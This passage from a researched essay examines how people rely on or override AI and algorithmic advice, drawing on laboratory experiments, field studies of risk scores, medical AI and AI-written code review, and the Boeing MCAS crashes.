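The second experiment had 485 participants, about half of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to make people rely more on the chatbot, but it mostly made them worse at the puzzles. Each person did one puzzle without the chatbot, and accuracy on it was 32.6% with the timer and 46.9% without the timer. People with the timer opened the chat slightly less often (49.9% against 53.9%), and after opening it they followed its wrong answers about as often as people without the timer (72.3% against 74.6%).

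In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, a timer lowered accuracy on puzzles by 13.5 percentage points, both for people with a correct chatbot and for people with none. People who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right under the timer when the chatbot was correct, well above what unhurried people managed alone. Shaw and Nave say that a correct chatbot buffers people against time pressure, but it raised accuracy without reducing the timer's effect.

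Paying participants and giving them feedback made more difference. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the chat's right answers (92.2% against 87.6%). This suggests they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since general suspicion would have led them to follow fewer of both.

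The people who got both the money and the feedback still did considerably worse when the chatbot was wrong. They answered 45.5% of puzzles correctly in that case, compared with 64.2% on their own, a loss of about 19 points. The control group lost about 12 points, but the difference between the two losses could be chance, because each person had only one puzzle without the chatbot. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

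### Specialists with wrong suggestions

Many people find the puzzles hard even without a chatbot, whereas a trained specialist can check the advice against her own knowledge. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI model's figures beside them. The researchers used a working model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors of its own on the others.

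The experts' estimates improved on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But a laboratory also needs to know whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test to work, and the researchers used a threshold of 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert moved from one side of the threshold to the other in line with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

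Rosbach and colleagues treat the 38 cases as automation bias and report a rate of about 7%, which they say fits the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. The rate is hard to interpret. The 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so bad advice could not have overturned a right answer. The rate must be higher among the cases where it could have. But experts' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold on a second look without any AI. No group repeated the task unaided, so the number that would have done so is unknown.

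Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to give a figure too much weight because one saw it before deciding. They fitted a model in which the final estimate was roughly 0.55 times the expert's earlier estimate plus 0.44 times the AI's. Leaving aside a constant in the model, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 29%. When the experts had only ten seconds, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Experts changed a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates whether or not they had a time limit, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it.

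Giving the AI's figure nearly half the weight can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is often sensible. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. But the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, although less strongly, so they could not entirely ignore bad advice.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists found a much larger effect. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong, and the share for very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3%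 to 45.5%. These results can't be compared directly with the pathologists' 7%, because they cover only the mammograms with wrong suggestions, while the 7% is a share of all the pathologists' assisted estimates.

Experience partly protected the radiologists, and Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Dell'Acqua found the opposite with recruiters. Experience may work differently in each task, since it can help someone recognise a wrong suggestion but can also teach them where they can save effort.

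Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgment.

### Doctors with a faulty chatbot

Doctors who know that chatbots make mistakes can still be misled by them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

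For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The errors affected half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points. The doctors with faulty recommendations also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

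The trial shows that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal. It doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without the chatbot, because every doctor had one. Part of the gap may come from bad advice misleading doctors and part from their missing out on good advice, but the trial can't separate the two. Shaw and Nave's first experiment included a group with no chatbot. Accuracy was 39.5 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with a right one, but only about 14 of those points were a loss compared with having no chatbot.

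### Does a person improve the result?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to examine both whether advice from an algorithm helps a person and whether a person is worth adding to an algorithm. Every experiment had measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. Many tested several conditions, which gave 370 effects in total.

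They used Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. A value of 0.5 means one group scored, on average, half a standard deviation better than the other.

| Experiments | Combination compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | Person alone | +0.64 |
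| All | Better of person and AI | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | Better of person and AI | −0.27 |
| Creating content | Better of person and AI | +0.19 |
| AI stronger than person | Better of person and AI | −0.54 |
| Person stronger than AI | Better of person and AI | +0.46 |

People with an AI usually did better than people alone, but usually worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one of the experiments, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the same researchers used the same set-up to have people classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help.

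Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. For example, someone who knows birds can see which of the AI's answers are wrong, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding who is right when she and the AI disagree.

The losses where the AI was stronger count against the idea that people defer too much. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If people had accepted every output, they would have matched the AI's score and there would have been no loss. So they must have overridden the AI in the wrong cases. They may also have followed some of its mistakes, but on average they would have done better by always deferring. The gains where the person was stronger also suggest that people didn't simply defer,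 because accepting every output would have lowered their score to the AI's.

The average is a poor guide to how any particular system will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute almost 98% of the variation in results to differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 effects and isn't clearly different from zero, although it is clearly different from the loss for decisions. To choose between the person and the algorithm, an institution also has to know which performs better, and many have never measured either. Where the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison may be between the person using the algorithm and the person alone.

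### Newer models

The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between January 2020 and June 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few can have tested the kind of chatbot that people now use at work.

Some later trials fit the same pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, the doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. If the doctors with access could have recognised the model's better answers, they relied on it too little.

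How much a model helps doctors may depend as much on their training as on the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares several trials and mentions a later one in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. It adds that the benefits may be larger when doctors are trained in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow.

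If the pattern in the meta-analysis continues, better models should widen the range of tasks in which the AI alone beats the combination of person and AI. They should also help people more, since the average gain over people working alone was 0.74 when the AI was stronger. But people may defer more as models improve and gain a better reputation. The gap that Vaccaro and colleagues measured between the combination and the AI alone would then shrink because people had stopped overruling the model, and they would also stop catching the errors it still made.

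No trial discussed here settles the question for current models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors used the newer ChatGPT-5.1. But the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations every doctor received, so the result doesn't show how often the newer model goes wrong or how doctors handle its own errors. The −0.23 figure is best read as an average for systems from 2020 to 2023. The reason behind it is more likely to apply to later systems, because a person can improve on a strong model only by recognising some of its mistakes.

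### Planted errors and low stakes

The chatbot was wrong half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and the doctors in the faulty group in Pakistan also received errors in half their cases. After the first ten mammograms, the radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the rest. Researchers plant this many errors to have enough to study, but an office would be unlikely to buy a tool it knew was wrong this often.

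Because the advice in these experiments is often wrong, they probably overstate how many decisions bad advice would spoil, and may understate how likely a reviewer is to miss any one error. With the figures from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a chatbot that is wrong half the time spoils about seven answers in every 100. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, it would spoil fewer than one in 100. But they might behave differently. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made less effort with a better algorithm, and people in the cockpit experiments were more complacent when a system failed at a constant rate. Someone who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may be much less ready for a bad one than someone who has seen three.

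Planted errors can also differ from the errors a system makes on its own. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people already found tempting, and the trial of 44 doctors used errors that researchers had written. A real model's mistakes may be more obvious or harder to see. The pathology experiment was small, but it is useful here because the experts faced the model's own errors.

Almost nobody in these experiments had much to lose. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a wrong answer cost a participant at most 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery. No patient depended on the pathologists' estimates. Shaw and Nave's result with money and feedback and Skitka's earlier finding on accountability both suggest that people catch more errors when they have a reason to. People working in a court or hospital presumably have a stronger reason than a small bonus.

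Consequences at work can also make people more likely to follow the algorithm. If a caseworker has to justify every override in writing but can accept a score with one click, accepting is safest for her. She may also expect more blame for overruling a correct fraud flag than for following a wrong one. Participants in these experiments faced no such imbalance, so their results can't show how strongly it would affect a reviewer.

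Shaw and Nave's experiments also don't show how people's use of AI changes over time. They studied a single set of puzzles, and Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, that the experiments do not give a complete picture of how people use AI in ordinary life. Over several months, a reviewer might learn where a tool is weak, or might lose the skill needed to notice its weaknesses.

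### Algorithm aversion

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people seemed too reluctant to use an algorithm. In one task, participants used business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. Some participants first saw how an algorithm's forecasts had turned out. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion".

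Madhavan and Wiegmann had found something similar in their luggage task. The trust ratings for human and automated "novices" and "experts" came from people who had read about the advisers but not yet used them. In a second experiment, people screened luggage with advisers that were right either 90% or 70% of the time. At both accuracy levels, they accepted more advice from an automated "novice" than from a human one. But at 70%, they became less willing to follow the automated "expert" than the human "expert". They seem to have expected more from an expert machine and judged its mistakes more harshly.

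In contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, a tendency they called "algorithm appreciation". Rosbach and colleagues report that people in that research moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice, compared with the usual 30%.

Much of the disagreement may come from what people had seen. Dietvorst's participants watched the algorithm make mistakes before they chose, while people who have never seen an algorithm fail have only its reputation to go on. This fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people rejected more than twice as many wrong answers when they got feedback. But those people did not turn against the chatbot in general, since they followed its right answers slightly more often. (The follow rates cover only puzzles where people opened the chat, and anyone who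 had gone off it could have left it closed.)

The tasks also differ in whether people can check the advice. Someone who suspects the chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is wrong can do the sum herself. Nobody can check in advance a forecast of how a student will do, so a person who has lost confidence in the algorithm can only rely less on all its forecasts. A bail score is also a forecast, so a judge who has seen one fail badly may start ignoring good scores along with bad ones.

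Reviewers who never see an algorithm's mistakes have less reason to stop relying on it. A caseworker who never learns how her cases turned out is closer to the participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, who got no feedback and rejected only one in five of the wrong AI answers they consulted.

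## Studies of decision systems in use

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which of a system's outputs were wrong, so they usually compare decisions from before and after the system came into use, or look for an accident that changed its outputs but nothing else.

### Judges who went their own way

Kentucky has used some kind of pretrial scoring since the 1970s, and a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score whenever they set bail. A low or moderate score came with a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail, but the judge could reject it. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* uses records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail before and after the law. Judges changed the kind of bail they set considerably but released only slightly more people, and both changes faded. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the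 initial effect had gone by the beginning of 2016, that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Habit is the usual explanation for the drift, but judges may also have learned from how releases turned out. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose after the law too, and a judge who sees releases go wrong has a reason to grant fewer. The law covered the whole state at once, so other changes in Kentucky's courts could explain part of the drift.

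Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations judges received changed but the predictions stayed the same. The recommendations had their own effect on bail decisions, so judges were paying at least some attention to the system. A recommendation may also give a judge some protection from blame, because she can point to it if the defendant is later arrested.

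Virginia adopted risk scores for sentencing across the state in 2002 to send fewer people to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

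Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider the young less blameworthy. A judge who departs from the score for this reason may still agree with its prediction, because she is also weighing blame, which the score doesn't measure. To call her decision under-reliance, one would first have to decide what the right sentence was.

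Judges may also have found it hard to follow a recommendation to keep a low-risk offender out of prison when their county had no treatment programme. Garrett and Monahan (2020) call this explanation the treatment-resource hypothesis in *Judging Risk*.

Agreement with a score can be just as hard to interpret. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically, to cope with competing pressures from their institutions. A judge who cites the score only when it supports the decision she already prefers will often agree with it without deferring to it.

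### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the children are to have further trouble, such as removal from home. If the estimated risk of removal is 18 or higher, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to reject it.

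For some time the software miscalculated some of the scores, mainly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. Most scores were right or close to right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident for a test that no ethics board would approve as an experiment. They recalculated the scores and compared the correct ones with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, including the months before the score existed. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

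Workers did use the score. After it was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of calls, but they chose different ones. The share they investigated of calls that met the criteria for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers did not follow the displayed scores blindly, though. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The outcomes suggest that they chose well, since social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but to only 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

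They were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the top of the scale, an inflated score made no clear difference to how closely they followed the score.

A worker could produce most of this pattern without noticing an error. If she gave some weight to the score and some to her own reading of the case, as the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment did, she would investigate more of the underestimated families because their files looked worse. But this explanation doesn't fit well for families who should have had the mandatory label. Workers investigated about the same share of them whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

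The recalculated scores may also be inaccurate because some records had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations led to some of these changes, the recalculated scores would match the workers' decisions better than they should. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

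The researchers suggest several reasons why workers caught so many errors. The workers had heard the call, had access to the original records, which still contained the correct information, and had time to check them. They had also learned the job without a score. The system gave them only a number, without an explanation. An explanation might have helped them spot the fault, but it might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to check the records.

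The county's experience also differs from Kentucky's on race. In Allegheny County, workers became slightly more likely to investigate white children and slightly less likely to investigate Black children. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Albright, in which Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. (Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention there once she allowed for different regional trends.)

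### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the system calculated a score from the answers and some demographic data. According to GISWatch, each entry earned between 0 and 8 points. The total determined the person's profile, and therefore what help they could apply for. According to an article from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile had the poorest access to help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there.

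Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The low rate suggests that clerks across the country approved profiles without properly checking them, but agreement rates can mislead, and there is no independent measure of which profiles were wrong.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Trust therefore doesn't seem to be why the clerks left the profiles unchanged.

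The main rival explanation is that clerks used their judgment earlier, while entering the answers. The interview questions sounded open, but clerks had to fit every reply to a fixed list. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22 permitted answers, and the clerk had to decide which one matched what the person had said. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found through fieldwork that operating the system took a great deal of discretion. A clerk who chose the answers with a particular profile in mind would have no reason to change the result afterwards, so the override figures would not show her influence on the outcome.

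This is still a retrofit, because the clerk has to fit a person's circumstances into menu options. The government kept the scoring rules secret, so she may have to guess how each option affects the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, also trace discrepancies between the algorithm and the law it was supposed to implement, which a clerk had little chance of noticing.

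A clerk who left the profile unchanged was also doing what the policy intended. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that critics had accused the old system of giving clerks too much discretion and favouring people who were easy to place, and that the government presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country. It would be odd to introduce a system to limit clerks' judgment and then rely on that judgment to correct it. The opposition came from outside the job centres. Many unemployed people complained about their profiles through administrative law, and Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Court before the government scrapped it.

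### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Medical researchers have tested Bainbridge's prediction that a skill fades when a machine does the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was used, so the same doctors examined some patients with it and some without.

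The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, 795 from about three months before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be quite small or very large.

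After the software was introduced, the examination date determined whether it was used, but nothing ensured that patients examined before its introduction were comparable with those examined after. Patients in the second period were a little younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. However, the records lacked the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation or a trend over time could also have contributed.

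The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, though they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference.

Even if the fall was real, the doctors may have picked up a habit rather than lost a skill. They were alternating between days with and without the software, and a doctor used to waiting for a box to appear around a polyp may search the screen less actively on days when no box will appear. Earlier eye-tracking research found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when this kind of software was on. Such a habit could disappear soon after doctors stopped using the software.

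In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 5,013 colonoscopies done by thirteen doctors in Norway before they had the software, while they had it and after it was removed. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

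| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, since they were still using the software on other patients.

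The Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate but is compatible with a true fall of about five percentage points. The software also hadn't improved these doctors' results while it was on. They may never have relied on it, in which case they had little to lose when it was turned off. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

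Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates did not decline after the software arrived. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. The colonoscopy studies produced one worrying result and two reassuring ones, but none measured doctors who had gone without practice for long.

Radiation oncologists reported something closer to passivity. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI planning system at five sites of a North American hospital system. The software drafts a plan for how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and clinicians review and adjust it. The study included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked. The 42 participants included doctors,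 physicists, the dosimetrists who prepare treatment plans, and administrators.

The system succeeded by the hospital's usual measures. Planning became 15% faster, some measures of plan quality improved, and clinicians said they felt more confident. After a few months, though, some began to worry. One specialist said "I approve too quickly", and another participant accepted an AI suggestion despite having "no idea" why it was made. Ehsan and colleagues call the gradual dulling of judgment "intuition rust" and argue that it causes harm before any performance figure changes.

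Clinicians' own accounts are good evidence of how they worked, but weaker evidence that they had become worse at it. Several different plans may be valid for the same patient, so a quick approval isn't necessarily a mistake. Many participants also thought AI was there to sideline or replace them, which could have made them quicker to notice a loss of skill. During the year, the researchers added a display of who had done what to a plan, when and why, so the later part of the study doesn't show what would have happened without that change.

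### Code review when the code keeps coming

Software companies keep unusually complete records of human review. A programmer who wants to change the code submits a "pull request", and normally a colleague reads it and comments, asks for changes or approves it. Someone then merges the change into the product. If the change causes trouble, someone may later revert (undo) it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written changes.

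The reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
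| Review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approving about twice as many as before without comment. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. This suggests that the rise in silent approvals came from workload rather than from trust in the AI. Reviewers could read only a fairly fixed number of changes carefully, and the company let more and more through without a careful reading.

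Some of that was a management decision. Late in the study, the company began to let AI review and automatic approval handle some changes. The company gave up a check it used to have, but these changes aren't evidence that anyone was passive, because no one was supposed to read them.

Meanwhile, the quality indicators changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged went from 91% beforehand to 85% at the end, which He and colleagues treat as nearly flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

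The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality because it depends on reviewers' decisions. If they approve everything, nearly everything gets merged, whether or not the code is good. Reverts are more informative because they depend on what happens after review, and a sudden increase in broken code should have led to more of them. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

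But the rate of bad changes can hold steady while review gets worse. Suppose 8% of submitted changes are defective and reviewers miss half of them, so 4% of all changes are defects that get through. If AI then lowers the share of defective changes to 5% and hurried reviewers miss 80% of those, the rate is still 4%. It would also stay the same if review had rarely caught defects in the first place, in which case the company lost little by reviewing less. And if the number of changes has tripled, a 4% rate means three times as many defects reach users.

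Reverts also reflect only the problems that someone noticed and chose to solve by undoing the change. Programmers often write a fix instead. As AI use increased, bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that programmers didn't follow AI-written changes with fixes unusually often, but they checked only for fixes by the same author in the same repository (a separately stored body of code) within two weeks. Security holes, and code that nobody understands well enough to maintain, can take much longer to discover.

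This is one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI changes was typically about 8 points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", people reviewed fewer than 30% of changes by the end. The rate for this group was only about 50% before the AI tools were in use, so part of the difference between them and other contributors predates the tools.

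Open-source projects also vary in how much they review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. In the projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analysed, merging without review was unusual for both human and AI changes. Where it did happen, projects skipped review for 69% of AI-written changes to tests but only 25% of AI-written bug fixes, which suggests that reviewers were saving their attention for riskier code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five coding agents it examined drew more comments on average than human changes.

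### Why some people deferred and others didn't

The pattern found in the laboratory appears in only some workplaces. Oncology clinicians described accepting plans they didn't understand, and code reviewers approved more without comment. But judges and call workers often went against the score. These workplaces differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate a cause, though some explanations fit better than others.

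Having information that doesn't depend on the score helps. The call workers, for example, could hear a frightened neighbour and read the family's history. But people also need time to use the information. Code reviewers had everything they needed in the code itself, yet they read it less carefully as the work piled up. The company's records are the best evidence on workload because they follow one organisation before and after the volume of work rose.

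Accountability also matters, but its effect depends on what people have to answer for. Kentucky's judges didn't have to answer to anyone for ignoring the score, and many ignored it. Allegheny County required workers to get approval before rejecting the highest-scoring calls, but they still rejected about a third of them, so the requirement didn't stop workers who had their own reasons. The software company judged its progress by the number of merged pull requests. A reviewer who held up a change to look for faults slowed that count, which didn't include any faults she found. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, people who had to answer for their accuracy showed less automation bias.

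How people respond to an algorithm may also depend on the kind of question it answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that much research on automation bias uses diagnostic tasks, in which there is a fact to find, while research on algorithm aversion mostly uses forecasts of what people will do. Bail and child welfare decisions rest on forecasts, but the people who make them also care about things the forecast leaves out, as Virginia's judges cared about a defendant's youth. They therefore have reasons to depart from a score even when they think it is accurate. Poland's clerks don't fit this division neatly, perhaps because the government had designed the system to remove their discretion.

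Training is the hardest factor to judge, because nearly everyone in these studies had learned the job before the algorithm was introduced. If the fall among the Polish endoscopists was real, their average of 27 years in practice didn't prevent it. In Allegheny County, experience probably helped workers to read the original records and spot errors in the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether someone who joined the hotline after 2016, and has never screened a call without a score, would catch the same errors, but their data end in 2017, which is too early to tell.

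## Accident and public inquiries

Studies of judges, clerks and doctors show what people did with a system, but seldom what its designers expected them to do. After a disaster, investigators can demand the design documents and question the people who wrote them. But public inquiries follow failures, so they can't show how often people cope with the same fault without an accident. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning sign look clearer than it was at the time.

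### What Boeing expected of pilots

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The following March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

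Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the plane was already meeting the air at a steep angle. If a sensor showed too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

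Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS came on when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this analysis after the crashes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), and found that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing expected them to trim the plane back to level immediately and, if the movement continued, to follow a memorised procedure that includes cutting off the electric trim with two switches. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

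A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the guidance allowed pilots about four seconds to respond. It also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

Boeing's assumption about pilots affected how much protection it built into the aircraft. Because it expected pilots to correct an unwanted MCAS activation promptly, Boeing rated such an activation "major", the second mildest of four grades. If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", the design rules would not have allowed a single failed sensor to cause it.

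Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. On the real flights, the false sensor reading that triggered the stabiliser movement also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Pilots then had the harder task of picking out the stabiliser problem from the other symptoms. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

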